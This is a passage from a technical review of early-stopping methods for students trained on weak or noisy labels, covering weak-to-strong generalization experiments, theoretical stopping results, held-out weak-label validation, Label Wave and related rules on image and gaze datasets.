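EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training set, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Even if the copy imitated these labels perfectly, it would do no worse than the first student, so the procedure should limit the harm from overfitting. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the larger model knows about these tasks. If so, a better-timed stop would add little for models of this size, but this remains a guess because EleutherAI did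 not report how its students would have done if stopped using ground truth. It also concludes that anyone relying on such training would need a more reliable signal than ordinary human labels to check that the student has generalized as intended.

Wrong labels did more damage in mathematics. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large models on smaller supervisors' solutions to school problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH. They first had the supervisor solve each question ten times, and kept only the questions where its most common answer came up often enough.

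Filtering by consistency made the labels more accurate but also removed hard questions. As the required consistency rose, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the student worse. In a second stage, Shi and colleagues therefore had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained the original large model again on both sets.

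| Student and task | All weak labels | Filtered labels | Filtered and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% (PGR 0.07) | 80.3% (0.99) | 81.5% (1.21) |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% (0.51) | 71.1% (0.83) | 72.9% (0.90) |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% (0.66) | 21.2% (1.20) | 21.8% (1.27) |

The PGR figures exaggerate some of the differences. On GSM8K, the Llama student gained 6.3 percentage points of accuracy and the DeepSeek student 10.5, yet PGR rose by 1.13 for Llama and by only 0.39 for DeepSeek. This is because the Llama supervisor was less than six percentage points behind the student trained on ground truth, while the DeepSeek supervisor was about 27 points behind. PGR values above 1 mean that the student did better than the one trained on ground truth, so the latter's accuracy was evidently not a true ceiling on these tasks.

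Shi and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean the harm that wrong labels do to the finished student. They compare students after two epochs and don't report a peak and decline during training, so their results don't show how much of that harm an earlier stop would have avoided. Their remedy also requires choosing a consistency threshold. The best threshold varied by task, and the table shows the best results, which a trainer without ground truth could not have identified. On GSM8K the choice mattered little for the Llama student, because filtering alone gave between 79.0% and 80.3% at every threshold from 50% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes another way to select weak labels, using a model's internal activations to learn which ones to trust.

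### When theory requires a stop

The experiments don't explain why some students get worse with further training and others don't. Theoretical work suggests that the difference depends partly on the number of weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where that number is unlimited. The supervisor and student are two-layer networks whose first layers are random and fixed, and the student is much wider. As explained earlier, such a student has to stop training early to beat its supervisor.

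Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error can't fall below roughly the square of the supervisor's. If error is scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of about 0.01.

Oliveira and Paquette calculate the error in this model for every stopping time. It is the sum of two parts:

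$$\text{error}(t) = B(t) + V(t)$$

The first part, *B*, comes mostly from what the student has yet to learn, and it falls during training. The second part, *V*, comes from random quirks of the supervisor's first layer, and it rises as the student copies them. Their total starts at 1 and equals the supervisor's error after unlimited training, but in between it can be far lower than both values.

The calculation also shows that, when the task is a single pattern and the supervisor is capable enough, the timing of the stop can be quite inaccurate without losing much of the gain. Suppose the inputs have *d* dimensions, the task is a pattern of degree two (roughly, a quadratic function of the input), and the supervisor has $d^7$ neurons. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a student that stops at any of the times the theory considers between $d^3$ and $d^5$ has an error equal to the square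 of the supervisor's. If it stops at $d^7$, its error is the supervisor's raised to the power 1.4, and at $d^9$ the gain is gone. For a supervisor with an error of 0.01, the student's error in these three cases would be about 0.0001, 0.0016 and 0.01.

Stopping is harder to time when a task combines several patterns. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the task consists of a strong pattern of degree two and a very faint one of degree four. By the time the student has learned the faint pattern, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors on the strong one. Each pattern alone would allow the full gain, but no single stopping time suits both. At the best compromise, the student's error scales as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3, so a supervisor error of 0.001 becomes about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001. Part of the task may also be too complex for the supervisor to represent.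 If that part accounts for most of the supervisor's error, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

These results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which agrees well with the simulations. If something similar holds for real tasks, even a perfect stopping rule would have to give up some accuracy on the hard parts of a task to protect the easy ones, or the reverse.

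### Fewer labels can do the work of a stop

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student with a limited number of weak labels doesn't need early stopping. The paper uses artificial inputs that contain easy clues, hard clues or both, along with random noise. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it guesses when an input has none. But it correctly labels inputs that have both, and the student can learn from these what the hard clues mean.

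In the experiments, 30% of the inputs had only hard clues, and the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. The outcome for the student depended on how many labels it received:

- With 75 labels, it fitted all of them and stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy on new inputs.
- With 2,000, it again fitted nearly everything, errors included, but ended up more accurate than its supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect on new inputs early on, while it still disagreed with many of the weak labels. Its accuracy then fell as it went on to fit them.

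Timing mattered greatly only with the largest training set. For that case, the paper proves that at a suitable early point in training the student predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones, so the memorized fraction is zero. It doesn't prove the later decline, but attributes it to the shift described earlier, in which the mislabelled examples come to dominate the weight updates. In the experiments, accuracy often fell to about the supervisor's level, and sometimes below it.

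A version with altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar trend. The average student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so this is weak evidence.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give the student no advantage over its supervisor. Both are linear models of the same size, trained by the same rule. Each gets the smallest weights that fit its training examples exactly, without early stopping or any penalty on large weights. The student still beats its supervisor if the number of weak labels lies in a certain range.

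Suppose both models have *p* weights. With *p* or more weak labels, the student can solve for the supervisor's weights exactly and copies all of its errors. With fewer, the labels don't determine the student's weights in some directions, and it leaves them at zero there. This loses some of what the supervisor got right and some of what it got wrong. The student outperforms the supervisor if it loses more of the errors than of what was right, which depends on how noisy the supervisor's own training data were and how the inputs are distributed. In some cases any number of labels below *p* works, and in others only numbers within two separate ranges do.

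They then give the student more random features than its supervisor. The number of features can now limit what the student copies, just as the number of labels did, and the scarcer of the two sets the limit. If labels are scarcer, adding too many destroys the gain, but if features are scarcer, extra labels help. Zeinalpour and Najafi see the same pattern in language model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which a student given too many labels lost its advantage over its supervisor.

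A penalty on large weights can also replace early stopping. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression*, students trained with such a penalty beat supervisors trained the same way. Early stopping is therefore one of several ways to keep a student from copying everything its supervisor does. It becomes more important when weak labels are plentiful, which they often will be, since a supervisor model can easily label new examples.

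### Students with pretraining

Most of these models are trained from scratch, whereas the students of Burns and colleagues were extensively pretrained. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a reward model that starts with approximate information about where the features of several tasks lie, and learns one of those tasks from a weak supervisor. They prove that, under certain conditions, training can stop once the model has learned the new task, while it still has the features it needs for the others. They present this as a reason for early stopping unrelated to accuracy on the new task, so PGR would not measure the benefit.

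Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that a pretrained student may level off instead of getting worse. They assume that pretraining has brought the student's weights *w* fairly close to the correct weights $v_*$. Within that region, they show that

$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v_* \rVert$$

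where *L* is the loss on the weak labels, μ measures how strongly the task pulls the student towards the correct weights, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient. As long as the right-hand side is positive, an average training step moves the student closer to the truth. This is the case at any distance greater than φ/μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, for example, the student keeps improving until it is within 0.2 of the correct weights, and a more accurate supervisor would bring it closer.

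If training does end in a plateau, stopping late only wastes computing time. But the inequality guarantees nothing at distances below φ/μ, so the student could still come very close to the correct weights and then drift back towards its supervisor's weights. The large reward models of Burns and colleagues had also been pretrained, and their accuracy did fall before the end of the first epoch.

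## Stopping on held-out labels from the same supervisor

A trainer without ground truth can set aside some of the supervisor's labels and use how well the student predicts them to decide when to stop training. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping this way left students about 10 points of PGR short of their best checkpoint. But when label errors are random, the method can work nearly as well as stopping on ground truth. Toner and Storkey, who call it *Noisy Early Stopping*, worked out when it should succeed and tested it on images.

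The trainer randomly splits the weak labels into a training set and a held-out set, then applies the ordinary patience rule to the student's accuracy on the held-out labels. After ten epochs without a new high, the trainer stops and returns to the best checkpoint. The rule uses accuracy rather than loss because the theory behind it concerns only whether answers match, and loss also depends on the student's confidence.

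### Why random errors leave the ranking intact

Suppose the supervisor's errors are symmetric noise with rate η, there are *c* classes, and the student's true error on new examples is *R*. When the student is right, it disagrees with the weak label only if that label is wrong, which has probability η. When the student is wrong, it agrees with the weak label only if the supervisor happened to choose the same wrong class, which has probability η/(*c* − 1). The student's error as measured on weak labels is therefore

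$$R^{\eta} = (1-R)\,\eta + R\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{c-1}\right) = R\left(1 - \frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta$$

With two classes and 20% of labels wrong, the bracket equals 0.6. A checkpoint with a true error of 10% then has a measured error of 26%, and one with a true error of 15% has a measured error of 29%. The better checkpoint still has the lower measured error, but the gap shrinks from five points to three. The ranking stays the same as long as the bracket is positive, meaning the true class is still the most likely label, so the trainer can rank checkpoints without knowing η.

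The derivation assumes that, among examples of the same true class, the student's answer is unrelated to whether the weak label is wrong. This assumption fails on the training set, where the student may have memorized the errors. It holds on held-out examples, so memorization shows up there as extra mistakes. When Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with 36% of the labels wrong, the relationship between its accuracy on weak labels and its true accuracy stayed close to the predicted straight line for about 100 epochs.

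### How many labels to hold out

The formula applies to an unlimited supply of held-out labels. With a limited supply, random error can more easily hide the smaller gap. Suppose the worse checkpoint in the example makes all the better one's mistakes, plus mistakes on another 5% of examples. If the held-out labels are correct, all of these additional examples favor the better checkpoint, but if they are weak labels, one in five favors the worse one. Telling the checkpoints apart equally reliably then takes nearly three times as many labels as it would with correct ones. With ten classes and 80% of labels wrong, the gap shrinks to a ninth of its true size, and the trainer needs about 25 times as many labels as with correct ones.

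*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) argues that a small held-out set is enough. It shows that with 1,000 weak labels, there is a 99% chance that the measured accuracy overstates the student's accuracy on weak labels in general by no more than 4.8 points. In the two-class example, 4.8 points on weak labels correspond to 8 points of true accuracy, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring checkpoints. Comparisons between checkpoints are more precise than this guarantee implies, because it treats each student separately, while checkpoints tested on the same examples share much of their random error.

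Experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes give a better idea of how much accuracy this method loses. On MNIST with 80% of labels wrong, choosing the epoch with 5,000, 1,000 or 500 held-out weak labels lost 0.8, 2.0 or 3.8 points of true accuracy, respectively, compared with the best epoch. Training to the end lost 66 points. When no more than 60% of labels were wrong, even 500 held-out labels lost only about half a point. The loss stays small because ranking mistakes mostly involve checkpoints that are almost equally good.

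*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports much worse results. Stopping after five epochs without improvement on 6,000 held-out MNIST images gave accuracy as much as 70 points below that of the paper's own rule, which needs no held-out set. The paper suggests that small held-out sets make the stopping time too variable. But accuracy on 6,000 labels has a standard error of at most 0.65 points, and Baygorrea and Gomes did far better with a twelfth as many. Most of the gap probably has another cause, perhaps the shorter patience.

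### When some wrong labels are likelier than others

Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise that leaves the true class most likely is the only kind for which the checkpoint with the lowest measured error is the best one for every task and set of models. They give an example with three classes. For every input, the supervisor gives the true class 60% of the time, one particular wrong class 35% of the time and the other wrong class 5% of the time. A student that is right on 60% of inputs and otherwise gives the common wrong label will match 50% of the supervisor's labels. If it gives the rare wrong label instead, it will match only 38%. Even a student that is right on 65% of inputs would match only about 41% if its mistakes were all the rare label, so selecting by measured error would favor the less accurate student because its mistakes resemble the supervisor's.

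Some weaker guarantees remain. If the label errors are class-preserving and one checkpoint is the best possible classifier, that checkpoint also has the lowest measured error. Chen and colleagues had already proved a similar result for errors that depend only on the true class, assuming a perfect classifier exists. They also bound the true error of an imperfect student. For instance, if every class keeps its correct label 60% of the time and gets one particular wrong label 40% of the time, a student within two points of the highest possible accuracy on weak labels has a true error of at most 10%. But students rarely come that close, and the result doesn't rank those further away.

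Another guarantee covers supervisors that are less reliable on some inputs than on others but still spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong classes. In the formula, η then becomes the supervisor's average error rate, and the measured error grows by one more term,

$$\frac{c}{c-1}\,\text{Cov}(\eta_x, g)$$

where $\eta_x$ is the supervisor's error rate at input *x*, and *g* is the probability that the student's answer there is correct. The covariance is zero if the student's accuracy has no relation to the supervisor's reliability, and the ranking is then safe.

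To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions about photographs, half of them clear and half blurred. It gets every clear one right but 40% of the blurred ones wrong. Student A gets 20% of the clear ones wrong and every blurred one right. Student B gets every clear one right and 30% of the blurred ones wrong.

| Student | True error | Error on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
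| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 15% | 23% |

B is worse but looks better, because its mistakes fall where the weak labels are unreliable. Real students also tend to make more mistakes on inputs where their supervisor is unreliable, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero. But the checkpoints are still ranked correctly if the covariance is about the same for all of them, which is more plausible for successive versions of one student than for A and B.

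For class-dependent errors, Toner and Storkey can only give an upper bound on how much accuracy the rule might lose. If 40% of the labels in each class change to one particular wrong class, and the student matches at most 50% of the held-out labels, the chosen checkpoint could be up to 33 percentage points less accurate than the best one. They typically saw losses of less than one point, so the bound is a poor guide to actual losses.

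Class-dependent errors cause a further problem on examples whose true class is uncertain. Suppose the supervisor changes 30% of "no" labels to "yes" but no "yes" labels to "no". A student that predicts these labels as well as possible answers "yes" whenever the true probability of "yes" is above 29%, instead of 50%. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) notes that every candidate learns the same shift, and that held-out labels with the same errors cannot reveal it. Nikolaou used such labels to choose among learning algorithms on 15 datasets, a task similar to choosing among checkpoints. The chosen algorithm was on average 0.8 points less accurate than the best one under symmetric noise and 2.2 points less accurate under class-dependent errors. Correcting the scores for estimated error rates should help in principle, but it made no real difference in a cross-validated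 version of the test.

### Tests on images

Given these limits, Toner and Storkey expected the rule to do poorly on anything other than symmetric noise. They tested it on ten image datasets with artificial label errors, four of them with symmetric noise, and trained networks with six loss functions on each. For comparison, they used correct held-out labels to decide when to stop, with the same patience, and also trained for a fixed 100 to 150 epochs. The table gives the true accuracy on some of the datasets with cross-entropy, the most common loss.

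| Dataset and label errors | Stopped on weak labels | Stopped on correct labels | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% symmetric | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 60% symmetric | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| EMNIST, errors from a linear classifier | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

Stopping on weak labels did as well as stopping on correct ones in 93% of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss. This standard is lenient, because it was met whenever weak labels gave a higher average over three runs or the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In one EMNIST setting, stopping on weak labels averaged only 54%, compared with 75% for correct labels, but this counted as doing as well because the results varied so much between runs that the ranges overlapped.

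Even when stopping on weak labels does as well as stopping on correct ones, the checkpoint may also be poor. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent errors, training to the end beat stopping on either kind of label under all six losses, sometimes by eight points or more. A patience of ten epochs was probably too short there. Across all the experiments, stopping on weak labels beat training to the end in 75% of settings.

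The EMNIST labels are the most similar to a weak model's. To make them, Toner and Storkey trained a linear classifier that was right only 28% of the time, and replaced a random share of the correct labels with its answers. A student could learn to predict some of these errors. But if the replaced share is below half, the true class is still the most likely label for every input. This isn't guaranteed when a weak model supplies all the labels.

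### Why networks did better than the theory

Toner and Storkey partly explain the good results under class-dependent errors. Some kinds of mistake lower accuracy on the weak labels more than others, so the rule can fail if one kind becomes more common while another becomes rarer. But if every kind of mistake declines until the same epoch and then increases, true accuracy and accuracy on the weak labels must peak together.

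They checked this on three MNIST digits. For each digit, 55% of the labels were correct, 30% named one of the wrong digits and 15% named the other. The student gave the more common wrong answer least often at epoch 5 and the less common one least often at epoch 6. Five CIFAR classes showed a similar pattern. In both cases they drew the errors at random within each class, so the student could only memorize them. If the student can learn a rule behind its supervisor's mistakes, some kinds of mistake may keep increasing while others are still declining.

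Decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests on its features, did not show this regular behavior. Toner and Storkey trained trees of increasing depth on 2,000 artificial examples with class-dependent errors in about 42% of the labels, and chose the depth using held-out weak labels. The chosen tree's accuracy was 18% below the best tree's. A neural network trained on the same data reached its peak accuracy on weak labels and on correct labels at almost the same epoch. The good results for networks therefore depend on how networks learn, and may not extend to other choices a trainer makes using weak labels.

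The rule also fails when a wrong label becomes the most likely one. In one MNIST experiment, certain digits received each of two wrong labels with probability η and kept the correct one with probability 1 − 2η, so the correct label stops being the most common at η = 0.33. For Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise, the threshold is 0.9. Stopping on weak labels did about as well as stopping on correct ones up to these thresholds, but did worse immediately beyond them.

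### Students that score well on bad labels

Lewis and Fu (November 2026), in *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, trained small models to predict where a person in a video frame is looking. Their supervisors' mistakes were far from random. They kept the training images the same and changed only the source of the labels. The error is the average distance between the predicted point and the one a human annotator marked, on a scale where the image is one unit wide and one unit high. Always guessing the center of the image gives an error of 0.294.

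Lewis and Fu trained students on two sets of gaze labels that were easier to predict than human annotation but much less accurate. One set always placed the gaze on another person's face. They included it because a vision-language model returned the position of that face 93% of the time when its prompt gave that position. The other set came from the same model without the face's position in the prompt. On held-out labels from their own supervisors, the two students had errors of 0.174 and 0.172, while a student trained and tested on human annotation had an error of 0.210. Against human annotation, the first two students' errors rose to 0.303 and 0.325, worse than guessing the center.

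These scores would mislead anyone choosing between supervisors. Choosing a checkpoint is a separate question. To test it, Lewis and Fu used human annotation instead to select checkpoints from the same training runs.

| Supervisor | Error of its labels | Student chosen on supervisor's labels | Student chosen on human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist gaze model | 0.114 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Position of another face | 0.284 | 0.294 | 0.291 |
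| Vision-language model | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.308 |
| Vision-language model with object detector | 0.289 | 0.275 | 0.271 |

With the specialist, selecting on held-out weak labels gave the same checkpoints as selecting on human annotation. With the labels that pointed to another face, selection hardly mattered, because the student had imitated its supervisor and no checkpoint was much good. Better selection made a clear difference only with the vision-language model on its own, and even then the student did worse than a constant guess.

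Some students reached their best score on held-out labels after one or two epochs. They had learned from the vision-language model and object detector, in some cases with part of the detector's labels replaced by human ones. Their predictions had collapsed towards a single point, with 5% to 37% of the spread of the human annotations, compared with 76% to 83% for students trained on human labels.

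The weak labels are only part of the problem, because selecting on human annotation also favored collapsed checkpoints from the first two epochs. When a student is unsure, guessing near the middle lowers its average error. One group of collapsed students had an average error of 0.261, lower than the 0.291 of students trained on the face-copying model's labels. But only 6.9% of the collapsed students' predictions fell within 0.1 of the annotated point, compared with 16.3% for the other students and 6.1% for a constant guess at the center. Lewis and Fu therefore recommend reporting the spread of the predictions and the share that land close to the target alongside the average error. Measuring the spread requires no ground truth, so a trainer could use it to spot a collapsed checkpoint that scored best on held-out weak labels.

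## Stopping on training loss, confidence and changing predictions

The student cannot learn from weak labels that are held out for validation. Yuan and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and stopped it using held-out weak labels. Its accuracy was 80.3% when they held out 5% of the training set and 77.4% when they held out 30%. A trainer can avoid holding out labels by looking for the turning point in the training set itself, using the loss, the student's confidence or its predictions. But these quantities combine the student's progress on the right labels with its progress on the wrong ones.

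### Why the loss levels off too late

The training loss falls while the student learns the task, and it keeps falling while the student memorizes mistakes. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule that stops training at the first epoch when the loss has fallen by less than 1% over the previous five. On MNIST with 20% to 80% of labels wrong, it stopped at checkpoints 12 to 65 points less accurate than the best one. Training for all 200 epochs gave checkpoints 12 to 66 points below the best. The rule was hardly better than not stopping, because the student has fitted most of the wrong labels by the time the loss levels off.

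The level of the loss says more than its slope. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, and the student has learned the task perfectly without memorizing anything. The best it can do is give the true class a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.044. Its average cross-entropy on the weak labels is then

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{9} \approx 1.55$$

On a large training set, the loss can fall below 1.55 only if the student has memorized some of the labels. With 80% of labels wrong, this threshold is 2.26. A student that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30, so almost all of the fall from 2.30 to zero comes from memorization. But a trainer needs the supervisor's error rate to calculate the threshold. And a loss above it doesn't rule out memorization, because a student that hasn't fully learned the task may already have memorized some mistakes.

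### Rules that start from a known error rate

Some early methods assumed that the trainer knows the error rate of the weak labels. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed a two-stage method called Prestopping. The first stage ends when the student's training error equals the error rate. This would be the ideal stopping point if the student fit every right label before any wrong one. With 40% of the labels wrong, for example, its accuracy on the weak labels would then be 60%. In the second stage, the student trains only on examples whose labels it has recently been predicting, and the method updates this set as training continues. Another version ends the first stage using correct validation labels. It works better because students don't fit all the right labels first.

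The rule is also sensitive to errors in the assumed rate. If a trainer believes that 35% of labels are wrong when the true figure is 40%, training stops only when training accuracy reaches 65%. Even a student that had fitted every correct label would have to memorize one in eight of the wrong ones to reach that accuracy.

*Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data* (Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues, 2020) tries to choose when to stop training without using the error rate. The method tracks how much training accuracy rises or falls from one epoch to the next. These changes are large at first and shrink around the time the student begins to fit wrong labels. The method adds up the rises in blocks of five to seven epochs and finds the first block with a below-average total. It does the same for the falls, then searches between the two points for the epoch with the largest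 sustained gain.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, this method chose the best checkpoint, which had 75.9% accuracy. The known-rate rule chose one with 70.7%, and training to the end gave 48.8%. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of labels changed to the next class in the list, the best checkpoint reached 43.7%, while this method chose one with 42.3% and the known-rate rule chose one with 40.3%. Because the method compares each block with the average for the whole run, it can only choose a checkpoint after training has finished. Kamabattula and colleagues set its thresholds by experiment, so a new task might need different ones.

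Other rules use the gradients, including one that Mahsereci and colleagues proposed in 2017 and Yuan and colleagues cite. *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping* (2021) measures how much the gradients of two batches differ. While the student is learning what the examples have in common, different batches push its weights in similar directions. When it starts fitting the peculiarities of single examples, their gradients differ more. In the paper's experiments, this disparity usually followed the test loss more closely than gradient variance did, although both tended to signal overfitting at the same time.

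### Counting changed predictions

Label Wave, the method of Yuan and colleagues, looks only at which class the student predicts for each training example. After every epoch *t*, it counts the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, then averages the last *k* counts:

$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big], \qquad PC'_t = \frac{PC_t + PC_{t-1} + \dots + PC_{t-k+1}}{k}$$

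The trainer saves a checkpoint whenever the average reaches a new low. When the average fails to improve a set number of times in a row, training stops and the trainer returns to the last saved checkpoint. The weak labels affect the count only through their effect on the student.

In this invented run with 10,000 photographs, *k* is 3 and the patience is also 3.

| Epoch | Changed predictions | Average of last three |
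|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | – |
| 3 | 2,100 | – |
| 4 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 7 | 1,050 | 1,150 |
| 8 | 1,650 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 1,850 |

The average is lowest at epoch 7 and higher at each of the next three epochs, so training ends after epoch 10 and the trainer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 7. Averaging smooths out the brief dip at epoch 4, but it also selects a checkpoint one epoch later than the raw count would, since the count is lowest at epoch 6.

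Yuan and colleagues distinguish three stages of training. In the first, the student learns simple patterns and its predictions settle down. In the second, which they call "learning confusing patterns", it begins to fit wrong labels, and this disturbs its predictions on correctly labelled examples too. In their experiment, the student could no longer give the assigned label for eight epochs in a row on more than half of the correctly labelled images. In the third, the student memorizes individual labels and its predictions settle again. Label Wave is designed to stop training at the end of the first stage, where test error is lowest.

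Baygorrea and Gomes recorded something similar. With 80% of labels wrong, their student at first predicted the true class for most of the wrongly labelled images. Around epoch 16, it predicted neither the true class nor the labelled one for 36% of them. By epoch 200, this share had fallen to 3%. The student evidently often switched from the true class to a third class before memorizing the wrong label, which adds to the number of changed predictions.

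### How close Label Wave comes to the best checkpoint

Yuan and colleagues compared the checkpoint that Label Wave chose with the most accurate one in the run. The average gap was below one point in every setting they report.

| Data and label errors | Best checkpoint | Label Wave's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% input-dependent | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% input-dependent | 20.6% | 20.1% |
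| CIFAR-10, about 40% human errors | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Clothing photographs from the web | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| News articles | 42.6% | 42.1% |

These gaps are approximate. With two of the training settings, the checkpoints Label Wave chose had a higher average accuracy than the best checkpoints. This is impossible within a single run, so some of the figures probably come from separate runs. Label Wave also did better than stopping rules that use held-out weak labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the best of those rules. Part of this advantage comes from training on all the labels.

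A small accuracy gap between the chosen checkpoint and the best one doesn't mean the best one is good. With 80% input-dependent errors, Label Wave chose a checkpoint within half a percentage point of the best one, which was right only a fifth of the time.

In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues explain that the method can fail when few or no labels are wrong. Test error may then fall throughout training, in which case the confusing stage never occurs and the count may have no useful minimum. Strong regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting) can have the same effect. They add that early stopping may be unnecessary in these cases.

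That is reassuring only if the method then lets training continue. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large networks were still improving while they fitted 1,400 photographs of automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". A student's first guesses will match about half of these labels, so it has to change about 700 answers to fit the rest. If many of these changes came close together, the count would rise and Label Wave might stop a student that was still improving. Neither paper tests this combination.

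### A comparison on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes tested several stopping rules on the same runs. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units on the 60,000 training images of MNIST for 200 epochs. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random wrong ones and repeated each setting ten times. Before the main runs, they wrote down ten hypotheses. Five held, four failed and one could not be tested. They then added 280 exploratory runs with other data, label errors and training settings.

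| Wrong labels | Best accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when memorized fraction reaches 10% | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% |

The student performed best between epochs 3 and 6, well before it had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels. With 80% of labels wrong, that tenth amounts to 4,800 images, which is a lot when only 12,000 images have a correct label. A signal that responds only once memorization is obvious would therefore come too late.

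The study's own candidate was *statistical complexity*, a measure of how far a prediction lies from both total uncertainty and total certainty. For a prediction *p* over *N* classes it is the product of two terms:

$$C(p) = \left(-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right) \times \frac{N}{N-1}\sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

The first term is the entropy, which is 1 when all classes are equally likely and 0 when the student is certain. The second is the distance from equal probabilities, which is 0 when all classes are equally likely and largest when the student is certain. With ten classes, if the student gives one class a probability of 0.3 and splits the rest evenly, the complexity is 0.05. It peaks at 0.25 when that probability is 0.76 and falls to 0.03 at 0.99. As a student grows more confident, its average complexity over the training set rises and then falls, and the proposed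 rule stops training at the peak.

The table below gives the accuracy lost by each rule, in percentage points, compared with the best epoch.

| Rule | 0% wrong | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plateau | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Label Wave, no averaging | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, average of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
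| 1,000 held-out weak labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The complexity rule matched the established rules when up to 40% of labels were wrong, but failed badly above that. As the share of wrong labels rose from 20% to 80%, the best epoch came slightly earlier, but the complexity peak moved from about epoch 4 to epoch 32. At the higher shares, the peak came when the student's average confidence reached about 0.6, and Baygorrea and Gomes could not separate the effects of confidence and memorization.

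A likely reason is that the two are nearly the same when most labels are wrong. With 80% symmetric noise, a student that predicts the weak labels as well as it can without memorizing them gives the true class a probability of only 0.2. It can reach a confidence of 0.6 on its training examples only by memorizing or by being badly overconfident. With 20% noise, that probability is 0.8, so reaching 0.6 is a normal part of learning the task. Any rule based on a fixed confidence, loss or training accuracy has this problem, because the right level depends on how many labels are wrong. Label Wave avoids this problem by looking for a minimum instead of a fixed level.

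Averaging the counts in Label Wave did more harm than good in this study. Every two extra epochs in the average delayed the stop by about one epoch. With 80% of labels wrong and averaging over five epochs, the loss grew to 5.6 points. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that the count followed test accuracy most closely when averaged over three epochs. A trainer without ground truth has no sure way to choose between these settings. Baygorrea and Gomes compared 16 rules that use only the training set and favored Label Wave without averaging, but they ranked the rules using correct labels. The held-out weak labels also came from the test images, so the rule that used them did not have to give up any training data.

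When all the labels were correct, there was no rise in the count to detect, so the patience setting determined when training stopped. Increasing patience from three epochs to ten moved the typical stop from epoch 12 to epoch 37. Accuracy hardly changed over this period, so Label Wave still lost less than 0.6 points, and the failure that Yuan and colleagues describe did little harm on this task.

### Errors that favor one wrong class

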